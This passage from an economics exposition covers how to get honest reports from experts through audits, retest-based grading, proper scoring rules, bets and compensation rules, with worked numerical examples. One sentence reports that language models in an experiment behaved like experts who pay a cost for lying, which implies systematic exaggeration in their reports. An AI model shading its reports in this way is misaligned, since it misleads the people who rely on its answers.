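A principal may also discover a lie only after handing over the prize, when it can no longer take all of it back. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. When there are many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds a fraction of the rest, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist. If the penalty can take back 70% of the prize's value, a weak candidate who lies is certain to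 be shortlisted but keeps only 30% of any prize. To make honesty equally attractive, the principal has to shortlist 30% of the candidates who admit to being weak. When there are few candidates, the prize goes to the one with the highest claim, but the principal limits how high or low a claim can be.

### A grading rule that never punishes the truthful

Meir and colleagues also find that a cap on penalties forces the principal to be generous to people with little to report. In their main example, students mark their own home exams and a teacher can retest some of the students in class. The teacher wants each grade to equal the student's true score, while each student wants the highest grade possible.

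The grading scheme must meet three requirements. A student must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, whatever the other students do. A truthful student must never get less than their true score, even if others lie. No grade may fall below −x, where x is the largest penalty allowed. Limited liability is the case where x is zero.

The teacher sets a cutoff g. A student who reports g or less gets a grade of g without a retest. The teacher retests a student who reports a higher score t with probability

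(t − g)/(t + x).

A student gets t if the teacher does not retest them or if the retest confirms the report, and −x if the retest contradicts it.

Under this rule, a student can't raise their average grade by lying. A student who falsely reports a score t above the cutoff gets t without a retest and −x with one. The probability of a retest is (t − g)/(t + x), so the average grade is t − (t + x) × (t − g)/(t + x) = g. Any report at or below the cutoff also earns g. An honest report earns at least as much, because the student gets g or their true score, whichever is higher.

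For instance, with a cutoff of 50 and no negative grades, the teacher retests 37.5% of students who report 80 and half of those who report 100. A student whose true score is 40 can claim 80 and get it 62.5% of the time, or claim 100 and get it half the time, with a zero otherwise. Either lie yields an average grade of 50, the same as the student would get by being honest. Setting g = 0, t = 20 and x = F in the formula gives the consultant's 20/(20 + F).

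Students below the cutoff do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth, so the rule relies on them to choose the truth anyway. Retesting slightly more often would give them a reason to be honest.

The cutoff rule reduces retests by giving students below the cutoff more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues call the average excess the bias, and prove that no rule meeting their requirements has both less bias and fewer retests than the cutoff rule. Take any such rule and let g be the most that a liar can earn under it on average. Truthful students must then earn at least g, or they would lie, so the bias is at least as large as under a cutoff of g. A student who reports t and escapes a retest must get at least t, because the report may be true. To keep a liar's average down to g, the teacher must therefore retest that report with probability at least (t − g)/(t + x).

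The table applies their formulas to scores spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Cutoff | Average excess in grades | Students retested if the lowest grade is 0 | If it is −100 | If it is −400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% | 11% |
| 25 | 3.1 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 15% | 7% | 3% |

Under limited liability, a teacher who accepts a small bias in students' favor can retest far fewer of them. If some students have a true score of zero, the teacher must retest everyone to avoid bias altogether.

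Real distributions are often more favourable than this one, because fewer people are near the bottom. On scores from the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues could keep the bias under 5% of the grade by retesting 20% of students. They also model tax this way, treating the share of income a person may keep as the grade. On the American income distribution of 2013, everyone was due to keep at least 60%. A cutoff at 60% therefore creates no bias, and the authority audits 30% of people and takes the full income of anyone it catches cheating. Capping the tax rate at 25% instead reduces audits to 14.6% of people, with an average bias of 0.003.

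The rule is truthful however scores are distributed, but the teacher needs to know the distribution to choose a good cutoff. Meir and colleagues suggest setting each student's cutoff from the other students' reports, so that no student can influence their own. With n students, the bias then exceeds its target by at most 1/n of the scale, which is half a mark out of 100 in a class of 200.

### When the check is noisy

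All of this assumes that a retest reveals the true score exactly. In practice, a student who averages 80 may get 74 on the retest. The teacher then can't tell whether a student lied or was unlucky, and the cutoff rule would punish both kinds of student. Meir and colleagues therefore relax their second requirement to require only that a truthful student get at least their true score on average.

Meir and colleagues show that if a teacher grades the retested students with the standard quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule, and gives everyone else the score they reported, honest reporting is a student's best strategy only if the teacher retests everybody. They solve this by choosing the retest probability and the grades together, so that each student's average grade follows a proper scoring rule.

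In the simplest version, scores run from 0 to 1 and the teacher retests a student who reports r with probability r. Without a retest the grade is r + 1/4, and after a retest with score s it is 2s − 3/4. If the student's true average is t, the expected grade is

r(2t − 3/4) + (1 − r)(r + 1/4) = 1/4 + t² − (r − t)².

The student's report affects only the last term, which is smallest when r equals t. The student gains nothing by failing the retest on purpose, because the grade rises with the retest score.

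The same accuracy now requires many more retests. If true scores are spread evenly, the teacher retests half the class, grades exceed true scores by an average of 8.3 marks out of 100, and grades can fall to −75. With exact retests, the cutoff rule produces the same average excess under the same maximum penalty by retesting only 11% of students. Individual honest students can also do badly. A student whose true score is 60 gets 85 without a retest but only 45 if they perform as usual on a retest and score 60.

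Meir and colleagues give other versions that reduce the bias through more retests or larger penalties, but do not prove these are the best possible. They conjecture that, under limited liability, nothing does better than choosing at random between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

Noise matters much less if the teacher knows exactly how many students have each true score. Suppose ten students deserve 90 and twelve claim it. The teacher can retest all twelve and grade them by a scoring rule. If the teacher threatens to do this for the highest score that too many students claim, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest, and nobody takes a retest. But few people who rely on others' reports have such exact information, and each student's incentive to be honest depends on what the other students do.

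In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) let the principal choose among imperfect pass-fail tests after hearing the report. For example, a shop that offers a student discount can ask for a student card or a university email address, and some false claims will get through. Anyone can fail a test on purpose, as good pianists would if failing a piano test won a prize, so the principal can't use failure to identify the people it wants to reward.

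Ball and Kattwinkel work out when one test is better than another for checking a particular claim. Suppose a consultant with a strong case passes test A 90% of the time and one with a weak case passes it 30% of the time, while the rates for test B are 60% and 40%. If the company randomly treats a third of test A's passes as failures, A's pass rates drop to 60% and 20%. Test A then fails the same share of honest consultants as B but catches more liars, so the company never needs B. A third test, which strong consultants pass half the time and weak ones never pass, is neither better nor worse than A in this sense. The choice between those two depends on what follows from a pass or a failure.

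Ball and Kattwinkel show that when every claim has a best test, a seller gains gradually from better testing. As the tests improve from useless to perfect, the most profitable scheme moves continuously from the one the seller would use without tests to one that charges each buyer their full valuation. An imperfect audit is therefore still useful, provided that liars fail it more often than honest people do.

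### When lying or proving is costly in itself

Some experts dislike lying even when nobody will check, or must work to keep a false story consistent. Kartik (2009) analysed communication with such direct costs of lying. The consultant will be honest without any audit if this cost is above 20, but a lower cost has no effect.

Smaller penalties also matter when the expert reports a number. In the uniform-quadratic model, where the expert wants the action to exceed the truth by b, suppose the expert also loses k times the square of the message's distance from the truth. In one equilibrium, the expert overstates every value away from the top of the range by b/k, and the principal subtracts the same amount and learns the truth exactly. With a bias of 0.1 and k equal to 1, each of these reports is 0.1 too high. Near the top, the expert runs out of higher numbers to claim, so experts with different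 high values send the same message.

The language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment behaved much like experts with lying costs of this kind. But a principal has to know both k and the bias to make the right correction.

The exaggeration misleads nobody in this equilibrium, but the expert pays for it every time. Proving a true claim can also be expensive. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies creditors who claim shares of an estate that is too small to pay them all. Courts deter inflated claims by demanding evidence and fining cheats, but honest creditors then have to pay lawyers. If an estate of 100 owes two creditors 80 and 60, and proof costs 10% of the amount claimed, the creditors spend 14 in total even though neither lies.

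For creditors to claim honestly, proving each further unit of a true claim must cost them no more than they gain by claiming it, and each false unit must cost them at least as much as they gain. Under the usual proportional division, an additional unit of claim may bring almost nothing or almost a full unit, depending on the other claims. Honesty is therefore certain only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least their full amount. Zumer and colleagues find that an ancient rule from the Talmud does better for two creditors. When their claims together exceed the estate, the rule gives a creditor exactly half a unit for each further unit claimed, up to the size of the estate. Both creditors will then be honest if each true unit costs at most half a unit to prove and each false one costs at least half a unit to claim.

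### Audit threats in practice

Tax returns provide a large-scale test, because taxpayers know more about their income than the tax authority does and gain by reporting less of it. The consultant's formula suggests that many people should cheat. Suppose someone can save 40 in tax by hiding income, but would owe the tax plus a fine of 40 if caught. Deterring this person would require an audit half the time, and few tax authorities audit ordinary taxpayers nearly that often.

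Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. It told some of them that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

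The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall. The authority would almost certainly discover a wage earner's undeclared salary even without an audit, so the chance of detection is far higher than the audit rate. We can therefore infer little from honest wage reports about how honest the same people would be if nobody else had reported their wages.

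Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and neither affected income that third parties had reported. Because the authority chose the letter recipients at random, the difference between them and people who got no letter is good evidence that the threat itself changed what people reported. Higher marginal tax rates, which raise the gain from hiding each unit of income, increased evasion, but this effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance.

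The audits measured only the evasion that inspectors found, so the true amount of hidden income may have been larger. An expert's private judgement is also harder to audit than income, which usually leaves receipts or bank records. To check a scout's opinion of a player, a club could at most ask a second scout.

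## What a bet reveals about the bettor's beliefs

A bet needs only an event that both sides can observe later, whereas an audit needs records to inspect. The economists Robert Murphy and Bryan Caplan bet on American inflation, on terms printed in The American Spectator's *Economist Bet Fail*. Caplan would pay Murphy $100 if consumer prices rose by at least 10% over any twelve months before January 2016; otherwise, Murphy would pay Caplan $100. Inflation stayed far below 10%, so Murphy lost.

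At these even odds, Murphy expected to gain only if he thought the chance of such inflation was above 50%, and Caplan only if he thought it was below. Their agreement to bet therefore showed which side of 50% each man's estimate was on, but not how far from 50% it was. Murphy's estimate could have been 51% or 99%, and Caplan's could have been 49% or 1%.

### From one bet to a scoring rule

Several bets at different odds reveal more than a single bet does. Suppose the company offers its consultant ten tickets, each of which pays 20 if demand for the plant's product is high. The first ticket costs 1, the second 3, the third 5, and so on up to 19. A consultant with a strong case, who gives high demand a probability of 0.8, values each ticket at 16 and buys the eight that cost 15 or less. One with a weak case, at 0.3, values each ticket at 6 and buys three. The company can infer the consultant's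 probability to the nearest tenth from the number of tickets sold, and closer prices would make the estimate more precise.

The company could instead ask the consultant for a probability r of high demand and buy 10r tickets on the consultant's behalf. The tickets cost 100r² in total, because the first n odd numbers add up to n², and they pay 200r if demand is high. Suppose the company also pays the consultant 100 if demand is low, regardless of the report. The consultant then ends up with 200r − 100r² if demand is high and 100 − 100r² if it is low. If x is 1 for high demand and 0 for low demand, the consultant gets 100(1 − (x − r)²) in either case.

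This is the quadratic scoring rule. In general it pays

K(1 − (x − r)²),

where K sets the size of the payments. To see that it rewards honesty, take an expert who believes the probability is p. The expected payment from reporting r is

K[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = K[1 − p(1 − p)] − K(r − p)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise. An honest report therefore gives the highest average payoff, and a false one reduces that average by K(r − p)². The table applies this to the consultant with a strong case when K is 100.

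| Report | Payment if demand is high | Payment if demand is low | Average at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Some payment rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever then happened. If the maximum payment is 100, a consultant who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 would earn 68 on average by reporting 0.8, but 80 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

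The company could stock more tickets at some prices than at others, and the resulting rule would still be proper as long as some were on sale at every price. Leonard Savage's general result from 1971 describes all such rules at once. A rule is proper exactly when its payments have the form

S(r, x) = G(r) + (x − r)G′(r),

where G is a strictly convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The value G(p) is what an honest expert with belief p expects to earn. An expert who reports r gets payments that lie on the straight line touching the graph at r: its height at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not. The average payment is then the line's height at p. A convex curve lies above every line that touches it, so a false report earns less than G(p), and the gap is the cost of lying. For the quadratic rule, G(r) is K(1 − r + r²).

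The more sharply G curves at a probability, the more tickets are in effect on sale near that price, and the more an expert loses by misreporting there. Neyman's other standard example is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. It suits a principal who needs to tell a very small risk from a tiny one, because an expert who calls something impossible faces an unlimited loss if it happens.

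### Experts who dislike risk

The proof assumes that experts care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how the quadratic rule fails when experts also dislike risk. With K at 100, an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and reports it gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will give up 6.25 on average to avoid the gamble.

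Most experts would not go all the way to 0.5. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that under the usual rules, risk-averse forecasters of a yes-or-no event shift their reports towards 0.5, and more risk-averse forecasters shift them further. They give an exact formula for the logarithmic rule under one common model of risk aversion. At one level of risk aversion, forecasters report the square root of the odds they believe in. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8, or odds of four to one, reports odds of two to one, or 0.67, and one who believes it is 0.9 reports 0.75.

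These reports stay on the same side of one half as the expert's beliefs, so a company that builds whenever high demand is more likely than not would still decide correctly. But a company that needed a probability of at least 0.7 would reject a project for which the honest report was 0.8. With three outcomes, shading can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose complete success and partial success are worth the same to a company. An expert who thinks complete success, partial success and failure are equally likely for the first project will say so. Another expert thinks the second project has slightly less than a one-third chance of failure and no chance of partial success. That expert shades the reported chance of failure up to more than a third, so the company prefers the first project although the second is less likely to fail.

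Whether smaller payments reduce the shading depends on how the expert's attitude to risk changes with income, and in one standard case the size of the payments makes no difference.

If the principal knows exactly how risk-averse the expert is, it can adjust the payments to compensate. Liu and Saona describe every rule that works for an expert with exponential utility, where the parameter θ measures risk aversion. The payments are −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)], where G is now positive and concave (its graph curves downwards) and g(r) is its slope at r. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that researchers can only measure risk aversion imprecisely, and that it can change with a person's mood.

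Liu and Saona also ask which rules work at every degree of risk aversion. Only two kinds do, apart from some freedom in how they treat reports of complete certainty. Under the first, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The second pays a fixed amount if the outcome the expert called more likely happens, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. This is a bet at even odds in which the expert picks the side. Both sides offer the same two prizes, so even the most cautious expert prefers the side they think more likely to win the larger one. A principal who knows nothing about the expert's attitude to risk can therefore learn only which outcome the expert thinks more likely, which is all that Caplan and Murphy learned about each other.

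The principal can learn more by rewarding the expert with a chance of winning a prize instead of money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) develops a general version of this idea. Under the quadratic form, a report of 0.8 gives the expert a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. The expert either wins the prize or doesn't, so even one who dislikes risk wants the highest chance of winning.

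A rule also has to give the expert enough reason to study the question. Liu and Saona find that when payments must lie between 0 and 1, a rule with just two bets can always provide the strongest incentive to do so. One bet is for reports above what everybody believed beforehand, and the other is for reports below it. Suppose an event has a 0.5 chance, research would move the expert's belief to either 0.75 or 0.25, and the rule pays 1 for picking the right side. Research raises the chance of payment from 0.5 to 0.75, so a risk-neutral expert would pay up to 0.25 for it. A moderately risk-averse expert would pay up to 0.263, and an extremely risk-averse one almost nothing. But a rule with two bets gives an expert who now believes 0.75 no reason to report 0.75 rather than 0.6 or 0.9.

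### Experts with something else riding on the event

A homeowner who pays 400 for a policy that pays out 200,000 after a fire has made a bet that breaks even on average only if the chance of a fire is one in 500. The homeowner may well believe the chance is one in 1,000. The policy is still worth buying, because the money would matter much more after a fire.

Bets also misstate an expert's beliefs when money is worth more to the expert in one outcome than in another. Suppose the consultant owns shares that will rise if demand is high, so that extra money would be worth only half as much to them in that case. If they believe the probability of high demand is 0.8, they will buy tickets that pay out on high demand only up to a price of two thirds of the payout, because (0.8 × ½)/(0.8 × ½ + 0.2) is 2/3. Making the bets smaller does not help, because the distortion comes from the shares.

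Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler identified this problem in 1988. Scoring rules need a "no stake" condition: apart from the payment for the forecast, the expert's income must not depend on the event. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, extended the analysis to all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse experts. An expert who gets a bonus if the event happens reports too low a probability, because a low report pays more when the bonus fails to arrive. (The consultant's 20 for getting the plant built is a different problem, since it tempts even an expert who doesn't mind risk.)

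If the expert can also bet elsewhere, the report may not depend on their beliefs. Suppose an outside market buys and sells the company's tickets at 60% of their payout. The consultant can then buy every cheaper ticket from the company and resell it at a guaranteed profit, and has no reason to buy a more expensive one. The consultant will therefore report 0.6 whatever they believe. Armantier and Treich also find a region in their model of hedging where reports do not depend on beliefs.

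They tested the theory by asking people for the probabilities of events involving two ten-sided dice, so the correct answers were known. The control group earned money under the quadratic rule. One group had higher payments and another had only hypothetical ones. Two more groups received a small or large bonus if the event happened, and another two could bet on the event at low or high returns.

Higher payments made the reports significantly more biased. When payments were only hypothetical, the reports were less biased but noisier. People whose bonus depended on the event reported significantly lower probabilities, and the more someone bet on an event, the more biased their reports about it were. The effects were generally in the direction the theory predicted, but not always of the predicted size. Bias was also larger when the probabilities were complicated to work out, which risk aversion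 does not explain.

### When lying costs eight cents

The cost of a false report depends on the square of the error, so small lies cost very little. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery version of the quadratic rule on students in Pittsburgh, with a prize of $8. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and the students knew the chance of red, for example eight in ten. They were asked to report that chance, so the researchers could tell that any other answer was false.

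| What students knew about the payoffs | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full figures on screen | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full figures and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty gave the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw the figures mostly erred towards 50%, while those who saw none had no systematic bias. In another group, students learned the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

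The payoffs help explain this. A student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth eight cents. The lower report raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, and reduces the chance if it is red only from 96% to 91%. That looks like a good exchange to someone who doesn't weight the two cases by how likely they are. Some students wrote that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Students' attitudes to risk in a separate test did not predict who misreported.

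These errors can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, among participants who had not seen the payoff figures, but the gap disappeared among those who had. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online and found that rules that reward honesty in theory did not always produce better data than simply asking.

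A researcher with no reason to expect lies might therefore do well to tell people that honesty pays, without giving the figures. This is less likely to work with an expert who has a large stake and so a strong reason to work out the formula.

### Should commentators have to bet?

In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the clear favourite for re-election, offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's blog, objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a bet costs people more if they don't believe what they say, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

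Suppose a ticket costs 80 and pays 100 if an event happens. A commentator who believes the event has a 90% chance expects to gain 10 by buying it. One who says 90% but believes 60% expects to lose 20. That expected loss deters bluffing only if being believed is worth less than 20 to the commentator. Being believed may be worth much more to someone who makes a living from confident speeches.

One objection was that a bet would give Silver an interest in the result. Tabarrok replied that Silver should be happy to take either side at his own odds, so a coin toss could decide which side he took. Or the newspaper could bet part of his salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election. This removes his interest in the result, but it also removes most of the penalty for a false forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and publishes 70%. The forecaster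 would expect to gain 10 by buying, at 70, a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens, and to lose 10 by selling one. If a coin toss decides between buying and selling, the expected gain is zero. The false forecast only makes the winnings more variable, which matters to someone who dislikes risk. Letting a well-informed critic choose the side would restore the full penalty.

In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, Noah Smith (2013) liked the idea of economists betting on their theories but argued that it proves less than Tabarrok thought. The risk of a bet depends mainly on what else the bettor owns, so an observer would need to see the whole portfolio to infer the bettor's beliefs. Smith had bet with two people who each thought he was foolish to accept, but he had arranged the bets so that he could not lose. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, extended the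 argument by including whom people marry and how they spend their time and money in the portfolio that shows what they think. He considered small bets more like cheering for a team.

In principle Smith is right, for the same reason that buying fire insurance does not show that the buyer expects a fire. The disagreement is about how often this matters. Caplan, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, answered that people treat their decisions separately, thinking hard about inflation when they bet on it and hardly at all when they leave their savings where they are. He added that nobody can tell from a stranger's investments what that person believes about economic policy. Armantier and Treich's results are some evidence against him, since their subjects did adjust their reports in response to bonuses and side bets, although the experiment put these directly in front of them.

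Tabarrok's answer, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, is that even attentive people cannot offset most bets, because there are far more possible events than assets to trade. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market sells protection against that. Caplan makes a related point in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*. Someone who expects unemployment to fall may have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the fall, but can still profit from a bet with anyone who disagrees.

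Murphy's inflation bet had a complication of this kind, because he would have won dollars that had just lost some of their value. After 10% inflation, $100 buys what about $91 bought a year earlier, so for the bet to be worth taking, Murphy had to think the chance of high inflation was above about 52%, rather than 50%. His other circumstances could have mattered more. If high inflation would have left him poor enough to value each dollar 50% more, the bet would have been worth taking even if he had put the chance at just over 40%.

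### What the result and a refusal show

Caplan claims in Econlib (2013) that bets help to discover what people really think and to work out who is right, but a single bet at even odds does little to show who is right. Suppose Murphy's theory gave 10% inflation a probability of 50% and a rival theory gave it 2%. The low inflation that followed was then about twice as likely under the rival theory, so it should roughly double the odds in the rival's favour. If Murphy's theory had given 10% inflation a probability of 90%, the same result should have multiplied those odds by about ten. The terms of the bet do not show which probability Murphy's theory implied.

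Geloso (2016), in *Was Murphy Foolish to Take Caplan’s Bet?*, notes that other economists had also expected high inflation, and had a reasonable case, since central banks were rapidly creating money. Murphy had also lost an earlier inflation bet to David Henderson. In Econlib's *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012), Caplan praised him for not explaining that loss away, and concluded that people should not bet against the market for inflation-protected government bonds.

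Caplan has been much harsher on people who won't bet, calling them knaves in Econlib (2016). In December 2024 the economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib why he refuses to bet. Before that year's presidential election, he had put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 75%, while betting markets had it at 60% to 65%. If he was right, a $62 ticket that paid $100 if Trump won was worth, on average, $13 more than it cost. He did not buy one because a small win was not worth the trouble of opening an account, and a large bet would have risked money that also belonged to his wife. He also worried that strangers might not pay, and thought that many of the things economists bet on cannot be forecast.

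Sumner had published his probability before the vote and had nothing obvious to hide, so we can infer very little from his refusal. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, argues that refusals are still informative, because the prospect of winning should often outweigh such drawbacks. A refusal can be weak evidence of bluffing. Suppose half of all commentators are bluffing, that sincere ones refuse a bet 60% of the time, and that bluffers refuse 95% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance that a commentator is bluffing from 50% to 61%, while an acceptance lowers it to 11%. Where refusing is common, accepting a bet is much stronger evidence about a person than declining one. Robin Hanson, an economist who favours betting, suggests another innocent reason for refusing in Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, which is that offering a bet can look like a declaration of conflict, especially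 among friends.

What a bet reveals also depends on the odds. Someone who gives a neglected theory a 20% chance of being right should refuse an even bet on it, but may be doing more useful work than someone who defends the accepted view. Dourado and commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, fear that pressure to bet would push people towards conventional opinions. Caplan replies, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that this pressure would burden only those who think out loud and then won't back down when challenged. His reply is more convincing if people can name their own odds.

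Hanson goes further and treats a bet as a kind of argument. Other things being equal, people stake more on beliefs they hold more strongly, so a stake gives listeners some reason to change their minds. One commenter replied with an example of two engineers. One offers a bet that a circuit will work, and the other supplies an analysis of it. Listeners can check the analysis, but the bet shows only that the first engineer is confident. How much weight that confidence deserves depends on how often the engineer has been right, and an engineer with a good enough record hardly needs to bet.

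Cowen points out that science and journalism have a long record of success mostly without personal bets. Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, that most existing institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Tabarrok also values bets because the two sides have to agree on exactly what they are disputing, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Before Murphy and Caplan could bet on whether inflation would surge, they had to settle on a price index, a threshold of 10% and a final date.

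## Forecasters who gain from the decision

Someone who gains from a decision has a further reason to shade a forecast that settles it. Murphy and Caplan didn't have this reason, because their bet had no effect on inflation. Suppose the company asks its consultant for the probability of high demand and builds the plant if the answer is 0.5 or more. The company can observe demand whether or not it builds, perhaps from competitors' sales. It pays the consultant by the quadratic rule, K(1 − (x − r)²), where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if demand is high and 0 if it isn't. The consultant still earns 20 from the construction firm if the company builds.

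A lie costs the consultant, on average, K times the square of the gap between the report and the consultant's belief. The cheapest lie that gets the plant built is a report of exactly 0.5. If the consultant believes the probability is 0.3, that lie costs 0.04K, so K must be at least 500 to outweigh the gain of 20. If the consultant believes it is 0.49, the lie costs only 0.0001K, so K must be at least 200,000.

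| K | Beliefs at which the consultant falsely reports 0.5 | Most the company can lose on average by building |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 89 |
| 500 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 0.49 to 0.5 | 2 |

No value of K deters every lie. The lies that a high K fails to deter do little harm, since a plant built with a 0.49 chance of high demand loses only 2 on average. But a high K makes the payments absurdly large. With K at 200,000, a forecaster who reports 0.8 is paid 120,000 more if demand is high than if it is low, although the advice is worth at most 20.

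The company could raise the bar instead. With K at 500 and a bar of 0.7, a consultant will give up as much as 20 in score to claim 0.7, so only one who believes 0.5 or more will do it. The company then builds exactly when it should. But it can no longer tell a belief of 0.5 from one of 0.7, and the right bar depends on the exact size of the stake.

### Subtracting the stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes removing the expert's motive to lie. The principal pays a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The consultant would get K(1 − (x − r)²) from the company if it does not build, and 20 less if it does. The construction firm's payment of 20 makes up the difference, so the consultant receives the quadratic score either way and the decision no longer matters to them.

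The stake may also depend on the outcome. For example, a division head might gain 30 if the company develops a product that sells, and lose 10 if it develops one that fails. The company then deducts 30 after a success and adds 10 after a failure.

Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule and describes every one that works. Let d(r) be the decision that follows report r, and b(d, x) the expert's gain from decision d when the outcome is x. For a yes-or-no event, honesty is optimal exactly when the payment has the form

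C(r, x) = G(r) + (x − r)G′(r) − b(d(r), x),

where G is a convex function. If G is strictly convex, every lie costs the expert something.

One direction of the proof is short. Adding the stake back to the payment gives the expert a total of G(r) + (x − r)G′(r). This is Savage's form of a proper scoring rule, so the expert does best by reporting honestly.

Conversely, suppose honesty is best under some payment rule. The expert's total is the payment plus the stake. For a fixed report, the average total is a straight line in p, the probability the expert believes, because it weights the total in one outcome by p and the total in the other by 1 − p. An honest expert gets the highest of these lines at every p, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function G. The line for report r touches G at r and never rises above it, so its height at x is G(r) + (x − r)G′(r). Subtracting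 the stake gives the formula.

This also explains why every row of the table above includes lies. Under an ordinary score, an honest consultant's average total would jump by 20 as their belief passed 0.5, and a convex function cannot jump except at the ends of its interval.

The company does not have to reveal its threshold in advance. It can announce the score and promise to deduct the consultant's stake in its eventual decision. The consultant only needs to be able to check afterwards what the company decided.

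### Who pays for the honesty

Boutilier defines two versions of the participation constraint. Weak participation requires that an honest expert never expects to pay the principal, whatever they believe. This holds if G(p) is at least as large as the expert's average gain from the decision that follows an honest report. Strong participation requires that an honest expert's payment plus their stake in the decision is at least what they would get from their favourite decision. An expert then has no reason to stay silent in the hope that the principal will choose that decision anyway.

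For the consultant, the two conditions are equivalent. The quadratic rule's G is K(1 − p + p²), which has a minimum of 0.75K at p = 0.5. This minimum has to be at least 20, so a K of about 27 is enough. A rule that ignores the stake needs a K of 200,000 and still allows some lies.

| With K at 27 | Strong case (0.8) | Weak case (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if demand is high | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Payment if demand is low | −10.3 | 24.6 |
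| Average payment | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| Average total, with the outside 20 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

The weak case is twice as common, so the company pays 15.1 on average and keeps 4.9 of the 20 that honest advice is worth. It kept 6.7 when it paid a flat 20 for a report of "weak". This flat payment is the compensation rule in which G equals 20 everywhere, and Boutilier shows that no rule satisfying strong participation pays less. For the additional 1.8, the company gives the consultant a definite reason to be honest, where the flat payment left them indifferent, and learns the exact probability.

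The principal therefore bears nearly the whole cost, by buying out the expert's stake. The cost can shift to the expert if the expert would gain nothing by staying silent. This company would not build without advice, so a consultant who knows this will take part for any total above zero. The company can therefore lower every payment by 20. In the strong case the consultant then pays the company 17.3 on average, and accepts this to get the commission of 20 from the construction firm. The company ends up with 24.9, more than the advice is worth, because it has captured most of the commission. This violates weak participation, and it works only if the consultant can afford the payments and is sure that the company won't build the plant without advice.

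Boutilier concludes that compensation makes sense when the expert's interests are close to the principal's, when the expert's stake is small relative to the decision, or when the principal can require a forecast, as an employer can. In the published version, Boutilier adds that outside consultants usually have very little stake in any specific decision. That may be true of a firm paid by the day, but not of a surgeon paid per operation or a broker on commission.

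### When the principal misjudges the stake

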